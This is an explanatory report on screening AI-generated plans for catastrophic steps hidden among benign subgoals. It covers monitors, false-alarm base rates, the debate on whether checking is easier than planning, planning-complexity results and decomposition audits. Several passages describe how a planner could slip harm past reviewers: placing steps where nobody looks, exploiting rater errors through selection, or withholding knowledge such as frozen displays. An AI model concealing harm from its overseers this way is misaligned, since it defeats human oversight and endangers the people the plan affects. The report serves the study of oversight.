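# Screening AI-generated strategic plans for catastrophic steps hidden among benign subgoals

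## Plans, steps and the ways a dangerous step can go unseen

Plan screening means examining plans that AI systems write to find any step that would do unacceptable harm. It has developed alongside AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop. An agent reads what has happened so far, writes some text or calls a tool such as a web browser or a file manager, reads the result, and repeats. People now give agents goals that take hundreds of actions to reach, and most of those actions are routine. Whoever approves the work has to find any harmful action that can be hidden among them, or any harmful combination of individually harmless ones.

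A *plan* is a written set of steps, ordered or nested, that a system proposes to reach a goal. A *subgoal* is an intermediate result toward that goal. The *planner* is the AI system that writes the plan and often carries it out, and the *reviewer* is the person or AI system that decides whether the plan, or a single step of it, may go ahead. Some plans are numbered lists in plain English, while others are forms with set fields. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) requires each step to name the tool, its inputs, the permissions it needs and an estimated cost, and to mark any irreversible action.

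Once the planner starts to act, it leaves a *trajectory*, the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and their results. A *monitor* is a system, usually another AI model, that reads a trajectory and flags or blocks harmful actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe any monitor by three choices: which part of the trajectory it reads, how often it gives a judgement, and how it turns that input into a suspicion score. Whoever runs the monitor picks the score at which it raises an alarm.

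In this report, a *catastrophic step* is a step, or a set of steps taken together, that would cause very large and irreversible harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines severe harm more narrowly, as harm grave enough to affect humanity significantly. A disaster at one hospital would count as catastrophic in this report but would not meet that paper's definition of severe harm.

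### A hospital plan with 200 steps

In an invented example, a hospital network asks an AI planner to cut its running costs, and the planner returns 200 steps under a dozen subgoals. Step 41, under maintenance, takes the backup generators out of use for overdue servicing. Step 96, under computing, moves the patient records to a cheaper data centre. Step 158, under buildings, retires an old alarm system that costs more to repair than it is worth. A competent manager would approve any one of these steps.

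The plan schedules all three steps for the same week, during storm season. If a storm cuts the mains power that week, the wards will have no generators, and staff will have no alarm to warn them and no access to the records that show what each patient needs. Patients on ventilators could die. The three steps belong to different subgoals, and the plan's other 197 steps concern things like laundry contracts and light bulbs. A review that went through the plan one subgoal at a time would reach the three steps hours apart, perhaps with a different person reading each.

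### Four ways a dangerous step escapes notice

A dangerous step can be stated openly and still go unseen because nobody reads that far. Suppose step 158 said that the largest hospital would have no working alarms for a week. A reader who spent three minutes on each step would need ten hours for the whole plan and would reach that step in the eighth hour. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in software work, where an agent can do more than a user is able to follow. They add that the evidence for a single decision is often scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. An agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset changes which population the analysis describes, and a user may have to put several fragments together to notice.

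A step can also be harmless alone and harmful in company. This is *combined harm*, and Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, give it an exact form. Let *I* be the instruction to an agent and *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ the pages it sees while it works. Their test tasks satisfy

harm(*I*) = false, harm(*o*ᵢ) = false for every *i*, and harm(*I*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) = true.

In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page alone shows that the hot tub is too hot for the client. Likewise, no single step in the hospital plan shows that the plan is dangerous.

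Other examples follow the same pattern. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) includes a university admissions case in which staff publish criteria, revise the weights in a scoring rubric and discuss how applicants fit with faculty. Each step follows proper procedure, but together they prepare the selection of candidates picked in advance. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. In a test on 72 trajectories, an AI judge that looked at one step at a time caught 52.6% of the violations, while a method that tracked the whole sequence caught 94.7% and raised fewer false alarms. The comparison somewhat favors the second method, because much the same rules that drove it also decided what counted as a violation. Even so, a judge with no memory of earlier steps is unlikely to catch harm that arises only from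 several steps combined.

No reviewer can check every combination of steps, though. A plan of 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples, and the hospital's problem involves three steps. Reviewers therefore need some way to choose which combinations to check, for instance by picking steps that share a date or a piece of equipment.

Then there are steps whose effect depends on a fact the reviewer does not have. A reviewer may see the dates in the hospital plan and not know when storms come, or not know that the old alarm is the only one on the ventilator ward. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out what such a gap costs. Score a reviewer by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful cases it blocks and the share of harmless cases it approves, so that a coin toss scores one half. Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the distributions of records that harmless and harmful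 runs produce. For any reviewer that reads a single record,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(*P*₀, *P*₁).

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of run produce records that look exactly alike and 1 when their records never overlap. At 0 the ceiling is a coin toss, however capable the reviewer. (Whether a person can judge the plan of a far more capable planner, even with the facts to hand, is a separate dispute.)

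Supplying the fact may not be enough. Xu's test case was an assistant that might reveal one customer's personal data to another. Models that received the true value from the customer's file, but no instruction on how to use it, averaged only 68.2%. With the file and an explicit rule for comparing the two values, all six models tested scored 100%. These models were roughly of the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generation, and newer ones might depend less on the rule. But Zhou and colleagues tested much newer models and found a similar gap between having a fact and acting on it. Their agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led to it, yet the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models still completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at or below 3.6%, in some configurations partly because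 they also left much of the harmless work undone. When the researchers asked agents directly about the same pages, the agents flagged the harm, which is mildly encouraging for review because reviewing a plan means asking about harm directly.

The missing fact can also be the plan's purpose. Hossain and colleagues found that their screening system did no better than a simple set of rules on one outside test set, because harmful and harmless requests in that set often led to the use of the same tools.

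Finally, a plan may be vague, with the harm in a detail that somebody settles later. Step 158 might read "retire alarm systems that are no longer needed", which a reviewer could sensibly approve, and the planner might not decide which ones until the week itself. *LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example request "clean up my workspace", which an agent could take as permission to delete important files. In a subtler case from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted an account with limited rights on a computer that people log in to remotely. The agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, so that every account accepted passwords, a weaker form of protection. Reviewers should ask for more detail, but some of it will always be settled after approval. Jones and colleagues argue that no instruction in ordinary language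 could list every constraint the user has in mind.

### Planners that intend harm and planners that miss it

The text of the hospital plan doesn't show whether the planner knew about the storms. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that harm would follow. Their example of a mistake resembles the hospital case: an agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misalignment or deliberate misuse, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. They also grant that this judgement depends partly on their high threshold for severe harm, so it applies less well to a single hospital.

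In practice, it is hard to tell a plain mistake from what Jones and colleagues call unintended behaviour. An agent that means to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save has made a plain mistake. Unintended behaviour is when an agent misreads the request and works step by step toward a harmful change. Jones and colleagues try to tell the two apart by reading the agent's written reasoning, though they concede that it is an imperfect guide to what a model is doing. The harm can also start with the user, and five of the nine kinds of planning risk in LPS-Bench involve a hostile user.

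The planner's intent matters to the reviewer mainly because it affects how far test results can be trusted. Tests on accidental errors give a fair idea of how many errors a reviewer will catch when the planner has made an honest mistake, such as overlooking the weather. But a planner that means harm can put a dangerous step where reviewers look least, so the same tests would overestimate how many a reviewer will catch, by an unknown amount.

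### When a review can take place

Review can happen before anyone approves the plan, before each action, or after the work is over. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes checking before execution, which is used to decide whether a proposed action should proceed, from inspection afterwards, which is used for debugging, audit and recovery.

Approval is the only point at which a reviewer can see steps 41, 96 and 158 together and still change the dates freely. The reviewer can also do more than accept or reject the plan. The system of Hossain and colleagues can allow a plan, block it, ask a person to confirm it or send it back for revision, and the hospital's plan clearly should be revised. But the plan is least specific at approval. A check before each action can use the exact generator and day, and by then there may be a storm forecast, but a check that covers only the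 generators will give no reason to object.

How late a monitor can usefully raise an alarm depends on the harm. Pramod and colleagues follow one trajectory in which an agent first commits to something harmful at message 25 and completes the harmful goal at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would come after the damage, and one at message 1 would stop the work before the agent had done anything wrong, so they credit a monitor only if its first alarm falls between the first harmful commitment and the completion. The harm from a catastrophic step is irreversible by definition, so a review after the fact can only help protect others from similar harm.

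### Recall, false alarms and base rates

Three numbers describe how well any of these checks works. *Recall* is the share of harmful plans or trajectories that the reviewer flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless ones flagged. The *base rate* is the share of all plans under review that are harmful.

The more steps a harmless plan has, the more likely a reviewer who checks each step separately is to flag it by mistake. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, a harmless 200-step plan has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of passing without a flag, so about 87% of such plans are flagged. To flag only 1% of them, the reviewer could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless step in 20,000. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the 87% figure, but longer plans still raise more false alarms.

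One remedy is to set the alarm threshold for the run as a whole. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) take a set of good runs, note the highest suspicion score each reached at any step, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of good runs ever crosses it. They count a run as good if it ends in a correct answer, though the method would work equally well for harmless runs. Their formula requires at least 299 good runs for a false alarm rate of 1% per run with 95% confidence. A higher threshold also lets more bad runs through, which lowers recall.

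A low base rate causes a different problem. Nobody knows how often AI planners produce catastrophic plans, so take 1 in 10,000 as an illustration, with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% per plan. Out of a million plans:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 flagged plans, 95 are catastrophic, which is under 1%. Catching all 100 catastrophic plans would barely change that share (100 out of 10,099). The false alarm rate matters far more. For half of the flagged plans to be catastrophic, the reviewer could flag only about one harmless plan in 10,500. The flag is still useful, because a flagged plan is about 94 times as likely to be catastrophic as an average plan, and the risk among unflagged plans falls to about 1 in 198,000.

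Published results can hide this, because test sets contain far more harm than ordinary use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of flags were correct on a set of runs in which 87% were failures, but warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates. If one run in 100 were a failure, at the paper's main setting of a 10% false alarm rate, at least nine flags in ten would be false even if the detector caught every failure. Pramod and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting recall, which does not depend on the base rate, at a fixed false alarm rate. But their limit is also 10%, which would mean nearly 100,000 false alarms in the table above.

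False alarms are common even on test sets. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from mainstream safety monitors and found that 39.4% to 57.9%, depending on the monitor and dataset, concerned safe trajectories. Someone has to investigate each alarm before dismissing it, and repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond to the next one.

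The people who investigate flagged plans can also miss catastrophic ones, and they can miss a larger share when targets are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of baggage or tumours in scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute such changes mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target, and less to a loss of ability to see one. In several tasks the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. These figures may not transfer to reading plans, but about 1% of the flagged plans in the table are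 catastrophic, the same share as in Wolfe's rare-target condition. If investigators missed 30% of those, the whole process would stop about 66 of the original 100 catastrophic plans instead of 95.

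## Theory: is a plan easier to check than to make?

The figures above are based on the assumption that a reviewer who studies a flagged plan for long enough can tell whether it is catastrophic. This may be false when the planner knows far more than the reviewer. Review can keep up with better planners for a long time if people can reliably check plans they could never have written. Otherwise, hiring more reviewers or giving them more hours won't help much. AI researchers have argued for years, mostly from general principles, about whether people can check such plans, and computer scientists have proved exact results about a simplified version of the question.

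### The case that people cannot check a powerful plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on artificial general intelligence, *AGI Ruin*, argues that people cannot reliably check plans made by AI systems much smarter than they are. In point 28, he argues that such a system considers options its reviewers would never think of, so they cannot go through all the possibilities themselves or foresee everything the chosen option would lead to. In point 29, he adds that a plan has its effects through a huge environment that people only partly understand, and he concludes that nobody can tell from inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.

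Point 30 is about what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people knew how to do this, they could do it now. A plan for a pivotal act must therefore rely on something the planner knows and people don't, even if it is only that these steps lead to this result. This means people can't work out everything the steps will do from what they already know. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

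Yudkowsky concludes that no plan is both powerful enough to save the world and checkable by people before they use it. His claim is limited to plans that would change the course of history, on a first attempt where a mistake is fatal, and he says he is not calling anything impossible in principle. The hospital plan is nothing like a pivotal act, since competent managers could have written it themselves. Points 28 and 29 still apply to it in a weaker form, because the managers didn't think of every way to combine 200 steps and don't know when the storms will come.

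The weakest step in the argument is from "people could not have found this plan" to "people cannot check it". Someone who could never find the prime factors of a very long number can still multiply two proposed factors to check them. A planner that has a decisive fact could likewise state it and point to the evidence. Point 30 therefore needs a further premise, either that the missing knowledge is too large or too strange to convey, or that the planner will not convey it honestly. The essay argues for both, but they are separate claims, and the second depends on the planner's goals. Yudkowsky has also allowed for an exception. In written discussions in 2021, he said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world, he would want researchers to pursue it at once, but that he knew of no such theorem.

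### The case that checking is easier

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) thinks that Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking and much too confident. He appeals to experience in research and development, saying that in almost every field it is far easier to verify work than to produce it. He mostly states this view, with little supporting argument, and adds that it is not central to his own hopes for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend).

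Christiano also argues that safety doesn't depend on one enormous act, because AI systems could lower the risk through many smaller contributions, such as advances in alignment research or convincing demonstrations of danger. If he is right, reviewers would mostly face more manageable work. He also expects that developers can train AI systems to raise strong objections to each other's proposals. But none of this removes the problem of combined harm.

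Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives a fuller defence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, using examples from several domains. Many mathematical puzzles are hard to solve but quick to check. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can judge staff in much less time than the work takes.

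His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was right, because both committees can miss the same flaw and accept the paper.

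Most of Leike's examples are about judging how good something is overall, whereas plan screening means looking for a rare and serious defect in something that looks good. His closest example is the market for nutritional supplements, which he gives as an exception. Buyers can easily tell a good phone from a bad one, but they cannot detect contamination in a supplement without laboratory equipment, and where regulation is weak, poor products flood the market. The hospital's managers are in a similar position, because they can see that the plan cuts costs much more easily than they can see that it leaves the wards exposed.

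Leike names two further limits that bear on catastrophic steps. First, work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to produce. Second, evaluation often relies on trying things out, and a reviewer who suspects that a program is dangerous cannot run it to find out. Leike suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding what a program will do from its text alone. A catastrophic step is irreversible, so reviewers cannot test it in the real world either. Christiano and Leike draw on ordinary experience that comes mostly from settings where people could test the product and fix it afterwards.

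### Plans that people carry out themselves

In the same 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested separating planning from action. Developers might build a system that is very good at making plans but can only write them down, and people would decide what to do with them.

Yudkowsky replied that this would help little, because the danger is in the plan. If a superhuman system designs a tiny machine, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the instructions to a laboratory or a person reads and emails them. Either way, the plan leads to whatever outcome the planner's search selected. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a 2022 post by the forum writer Raemon, similarly argues that the danger lies in how hard it is to search for powerful plans that don't also kill everyone, and that people mistakenly look for it in the AI system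 that acts.

Ngo then suggested having the system plan only for hypothetical situations, or give only a short, high-level description of each plan, which would leave less room for harmful detail. Yudkowsky granted that a planner that considered only hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he pointed out that someone could turn it into the more dangerous kind by giving it the actual situation, without changing anything inside it. He also argued that a short plan like "Go and save the world" is safe because it is no help. To find a short plan that did help, the system would need a great deal of detailed knowledge, and people would again be relying on knowledge they don't have.

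This reply is a strong objection to the hope that written plans are safe in themselves, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that they are safer. If people carry out the plan, they can stop any harm they recognise before it happens, and they may recognise more than a reviewer at a desk would. For example, an electrician who arrives to disconnect the hospital's generators may have heard the storm warning. If the plan is short, people also settle the details, so the planner cannot place harm there, but they lose the planner's skill with those details. How much this improves safety still depends on how well people can check a plan.

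### What computer scientists have proved

In classical planning, a branch of computer science, "easier" has an exact meaning. Classical planning describes the world as a list of conditions, each true or false. A step has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. A planning problem consists of a starting state, the available steps and a goal. A plan is a sequence of those steps that leads from the starting state to the goal.

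Checking a given plan is simple. A reviewer or a program starts with the list of conditions, confirms that the first step's preconditions hold, updates the list with that step's effects, and does the same for each later step. The last task is to check whether the final list meets the goal. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, by Behnke, Höller and Biundo, describes the check this way and calls it easy. The check takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The hospital plan would take 200 updates.

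The same procedure can catch harm that results from several steps together. A reviewer could add a forbidden combination, such as "mains power off, generators off and no working alarm", and test for it after every step. The reviewer would not need to examine each of the plan's 1,313,400 triples of steps, because the running list still includes the effect of step 41 at step 158.

Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

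Bylander's proof first shows that planning needs only modest memory. His method looks for a halfway state, which can be reached from the start in half the steps and from which the goal can be reached in the other half. It then splits each half in the same way, down to single steps. The method stores only a few states at a time but can take an enormous number of attempts. Bylander then shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning each move of a computer with limited memory into a planning step, so that a fast general planner could quickly solve any problem such a computer can solve. The result holds even if every step has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. With one of each, the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of well-known puzzles, but Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*,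 still describe its exact difficulty as unsettled.

So far this favours Christiano and Leike, with two qualifications. First, checking is quick only relative to the length of the plan, and some problems have no short plan. With 30 conditions there are about a billion possible states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them, which is far more than a person could read. Second, planning is as hard for AI planners as for people. Even a very capable planner will in practice write plans only for problems it can solve, and Bylander's theorem doesn't establish how hard those problems are for a reviewer.

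### An uncertain starting state

A plan is harder to check when the reviewer doesn't know the starting state. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts about the hospital are unknown, such as whether a storm will come, whether the old alarm is the only one on the ventilator ward, and whether a certain battery still holds its charge. Each fact doubles the number of possible starting states, so there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. To be sure the plan is safe, the reviewer has to know that it is safe in every one of them.

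A person checking one starting state a minute would need about 2,000 years. A computer checking a million a second would finish in 18 minutes, but with 60 unknown facts it would need about 36,500 years.

Some methods may be faster than going through every starting state, but none is fast in every case if the usual beliefs about complexity are right. *Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search* (Brafman and Hoffmann, 2004) proves that deciding whether a given plan guarantees a given condition is coNP-complete. For problems in coNP, a "no" has a short proof. Here the proof is a single starting state from which the plan goes wrong, and anyone can check it by running through the plan from that state. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof for "yes" that works in general.

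The proof needs a plan of only one step. Take any logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no unknowns and a list of constraints, each of the form "at least one of these must hold". Let the unknowns be the facts about the starting state, and let the single step turn on a light if the starting state breaks any constraint. The light is certain to come on unless some starting state satisfies every constraint. Deciding whether the step always turns on the light therefore also decides whether the puzzle has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody has a fast general method. The difficulty comes from the unknown facts and the number of ways the step's effect depends on them, not from the length of the plan.

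This kind of dependence is essential. In an earlier paper, Brafman and Hoffmann (2003) noted that an uncertain start is easy to handle when no step has conditional effects, meaning effects that happen only if some fact holds. But most real harm is conditional, as when servicing a generator hurts people only if the mains power fails.

Finding a plan when the starting state is uncertain is harder still. *Phase Transitions of Plan Modification in Conformant Planning* (2010) credits Jussi Rintanen with the proof that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory it requires can grow exponentially. Checking a plan is still easier than making one, but even checking can be beyond anyone's ability in this setting. The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly addressing different questions. Christiano and Leike compare the difficulty of checking with that of making, while Yudkowsky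 says that checking is beyond people's abilities, and both can be true here.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary cases are often much easier. Brafman and Hoffmann turned each check into a satisfiability problem for a standard solver. Even a very basic solver did well on many test problems, because the steps didn't interact in very complicated ways. Palacios and Geffner (2014) explain part of this in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*. They define a number, the conformant width, that roughly measures how many uncertain facts have to be considered together. When the width stays small, a plan that works from a limited set of critical starting states works from every possible starting state, and the size of that set grows only polynomially. Most of the field's standard test problems have a small width.

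A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that no disaster depends on more than three of the hospital's 30 unknown facts, but nobody knows which three. There are 4,060 ways to choose three facts, and each set of three has eight true-or-false combinations, so checking at most 32,480 starting states is enough to expose any such disaster. If a disaster requires a particular combination of all 30 facts, only one starting state in a billion may lead to it. Such accidents are presumably rare, but a planner with a harmful goal could aim for one.

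Palacios and Geffner also describe a conservative check. It marks every condition as true, false or unknown, updates the marks at each step of the plan, and accepts the plan only if the marks establish the goal. It runs in polynomial time, and any plan it accepts works from every possible starting state, but it also rejects some good plans. Suppose either the old alarm or the new one is live, nobody knows which, and a step switches on the new alarm if the old one is live. The new alarm ends up live in both cases, but the check marks both alarms as unknown and doesn't track the two cases separately, so it rejects the plan. In the previous section's terms, this check has perfect recall for harms that its model covers, but it raises false alarms.

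Behnke and colleagues show that checking a plan with nested subgoals becomes NP-complete when the reviewer must also decide whether the list of steps is a permitted way of breaking down the original task. A "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof, and here the natural proof is the breakdown itself. A reviewer who receives only the hospital's 200 steps has to work out which subgoal each one serves. It is worth requiring the planner to supply this information, because the reviewer then only has to confirm it.

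### From formal plans to plans in prose

When a plan is written in ordinary language, a reviewer with a spare hour may do more good by telephoning the ventilator ward to settle an unknown fact than by reading the plan again. Settling a fact halves the number of possible starting states, so settling 10 of the hospital's 30 unknown facts would cut that number from about a billion to about a million. It also makes sense to treat unknown facts cautiously, as Palacios and Geffner's fast check does, and to hold back an irreversible step until someone has settled the facts it depends on. Doing this for every step would hold back nearly every plan, so reviewers would have to save it for the few steps that could do great harm.

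Here too, danger is easier to prove than safety. Someone who notices that a storm in the chosen week would leave the wards without power can explain this in a minute, and the managers can confirm it. No equally short argument could show them that the plan is safe whatever happens.

A formal checker relies on a complete written list of what each step can do, and a prose plan doesn't include one. The hospital plan describes step 158 only as retiring an alarm system. If that system also switches the ventilators to battery power and nobody has recorded this, simulating the plan won't reveal it. Yudkowsky's point 29 is about this gap, which the theorems don't close. Software can check formal plans very reliably, but people first have to turn the prose into a formal model. If they let the planner do that, they are checking the plan against the planner's own account of the world.

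There is also no complete list of what counts as a catastrophe, whereas the goal in a formal problem is a short set of conditions. The managers could forbid "no power and no alarm" only if they thought of it first, and a stronger planner can find kinds of harm that nobody thought to forbid.

The formal results suggest that reviewers can check much of a plan they could not have written themselves, provided it uses familiar steps in a setting they know well. The results give much less reason to expect this for plans that depend on new science or on places where nobody has looked. Neither side has measured where the boundary between these two kinds of plan lies.

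### Selection against the reviewer

The theorems take the plan as given. In practice, a planner may consider many plans and submit the one most likely to be approved, which changes how strongly an approval indicates that the plan is safe.

Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful and yet looks better to the reviewer than any harmless plan. If the reviewer receives one plan at random, the chance that it is one of these is 0.1%. If the planner draws up *N* plans independently and the reviewer takes the best-looking one, the chance is

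1 − 0.999ᴺ.

| Plans compared | Chance that the best-looking plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Nobody in this example intends harm. The harm results from the reviewer's mistakes and a planner that seeks only the reviewer's approval. Yudkowsky makes the general point twice in *AGI Ruin*. First, people who rate outputs make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to maximise their ratings learns to exploit those errors. Second, training a system against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

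The table depends heavily on the assumption that the harmful plans look best to the reviewer. If they looked average, the reviewer would almost never choose them, and picking the best-looking plan would make the result safer. There is some reason to worry that they would look best. A plan without safeguards against a danger can promise larger savings than one that includes them, so a reviewer who overlooks the danger will tend to prefer the plan without safeguards.

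A better reviewer helps, but a planner can cancel the improvement by searching more. If better training meant that only 1 plan in 10,000 fooled the reviewer in this way, the chance of picking a harmful plan out of 1,000 would fall from 63% to about 10%. If the planner searched 10,000 plans instead, the chance would return to 63%. Tests on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this effect, since they would show only the error rate of 1 in 10,000.

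Selection also happens when the reviewer sees only one plan at a time. A reviewer who sends plans back for revision until one passes gives the planner repeated attempts. If the reviewer misses 5% of harmful plans, and each revision is still harmful but otherwise independent of the last, a harmful version has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Real revisions resemble each other, so the true number would differ. Training has a similar effect over a longer period. If developers reward a model whenever reviewers approve its plans, the model learns what reviewers approve of.

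Christiano and Leike largely accept this. Christiano doubts that any fixed scoring method would stay safe if an arbitrarily smart AI system maximised its score, and is most hopeful about methods that improve alongside the system during training. Leike says that people can over-optimise any proxy for good research, but that such proxies can still be useful for a while. Both positions are compatible with the table, which shows little danger at 10 candidates and a great deal at 1,000.

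Reviewers can limit the damage by reducing the amount of selection. They can ask how many versions the planner considered and count resubmissions. They can also set a standard and choose at random among all the plans that meet it. In the example, if nearly all the harmless plans met the standard, this would keep the risk close to 0.1% however many plans there were, but it would mean giving up the best ones. A second reviewer whose judgement plays no part in choosing or training the planner can also help, but only to the extent that the two reviewers have different blind spots.

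### Eliciting latent knowledge

A reviewer who cannot work out what a plan will do might ask the planner. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains the difficulty with this. Latent knowledge is what an AI system has worked out about the world but does not state.

Suppose the hospital plan also replaces the control room's displays with ones that keep showing the last reading they received. During the storm, every screen would show healthy generators. Even with a perfect forecast of what the screens would show, a reviewer who judged the plan by them would approve it. Yudkowsky similarly says that no way of scoring a webcam's picture can ensure that every world that produces a good picture is safe. The planner chose the displays and may well have predicted that their readings would be out of date, so the reviewer needs the planner to disclose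 this.

A reviewer could try to train the planner to answer truthfully by asking questions with known answers and rewarding correct responses, but this would reward two different strategies equally. The planner could report what its own information indicates is true, or it could predict what the reviewer would conclude from the available evidence and report that. Both strategies give the same answer whenever the reviewer knows the truth. They differ only when the reviewer would be mistaken, as with the frozen displays, and in those cases the reviewer has no correct answers to train on.

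In a list of difficulties from the report, Christiano notes that this problem remains even if people make no mistakes in the training examples. An AI system that understands the world already contains a model of how people think, and it could easily reuse that model to predict their answers. He adds that the known training methods seem to reach only questions that people could answer themselves with much more computing power, which doesn't always seem to be enough. The list also includes tampering that relies on facts or ways of reasoning so unfamiliar that people could not recognise it even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. Christiano, who claims that verification is much easier than generation, is describing a case in which verification fails. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about how soon such cases will arise and how much useful work AI systems will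 do before then.

There is a little evidence on whether AI systems withhold such knowledge. Leike describes comparing how well a model can tell that an answer contains a flaw with how well it can describe the flaw. If it does much better at the first, it detects flaws that it doesn't report. Leike's team found a surprisingly small gap, and afterwards had trouble producing a clear example of a large one. But the gap did not shrink as models grew, which worried him. The models were also from several years ago, the tasks were ones that people could do, and Leike warns that good results on easy problems may not last. Zhou and colleagues' more recent agents flagged harmful bookings when asked directly, which also suggests that models withhold little, but there too the decisive facts were on pages that anyone could read.

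Some consequences appear too late for anyone to learn from them. Christiano's list includes actions that have no recognisably bad effects for many years, by which time the world may have become too complicated for people to judge. A planner that foresaw such an outcome might be the only source of warning, and reviewers would have no past cases to test its honesty against.

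## Theory and training experiments: auditing a plan part by part

A reviewer who cannot judge a long plan as a whole may still be able to judge it in pieces. A *decomposition audit* splits a plan into parts, checks each part, and then checks the connections between them. The method suits a plan of 200 steps, but researchers have found, mostly through theoretical work, several ways it can fail.

### How an audit works

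The audit starts from a tree, preferably one that the planner supplies. The hospital plan's goal is at the top, its dozen subgoals below, and the steps at the bottom.

The planner or the reviewer then lists each part's assumptions, which must be true for the part to be safe, and its guarantees, which the part will make true. Suppose the maintenance part's assumption is that the ward alarm will warn staff of any power failure, and its guarantee is that the generators will be back in service by Sunday. The buildings part's assumption is that the generators will cover any power failure, and its guarantee is lower repair bills.

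Next, the reviewer checks each part alone, taking its assumptions as given, and both parts pass. Even a reviewer who visited the hospital to confirm the assumptions would approve both parts, because the alarm and the generators work today.

Finally, the reviewer checks that the parts fit together by asking what will make each assumption true when it matters. The maintenance part depends on the alarm in the week when the buildings part removes it, and the buildings part depends on the generators in the week when they are out of use. The reviewer can see these conflicts only by comparing the two lists.

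Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a similar problem in experiments where people debated physics questions. A debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, and an opponent who had to dispute a single claim could not find a false one. The researchers therefore let the opponent challenge the inference as well, by arguing over which answer the claims supported together. An audit needs the same rule, because a subgoal can be unsafe even if every step under it is sound.

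The final check covers only the assumptions somebody wrote down. If the maintenance part never mentioned the alarm, the lists would show no conflict. A reviewer can look for gaps by asking what else would have to fail for each part to hurt someone, but cannot know when the list is complete.

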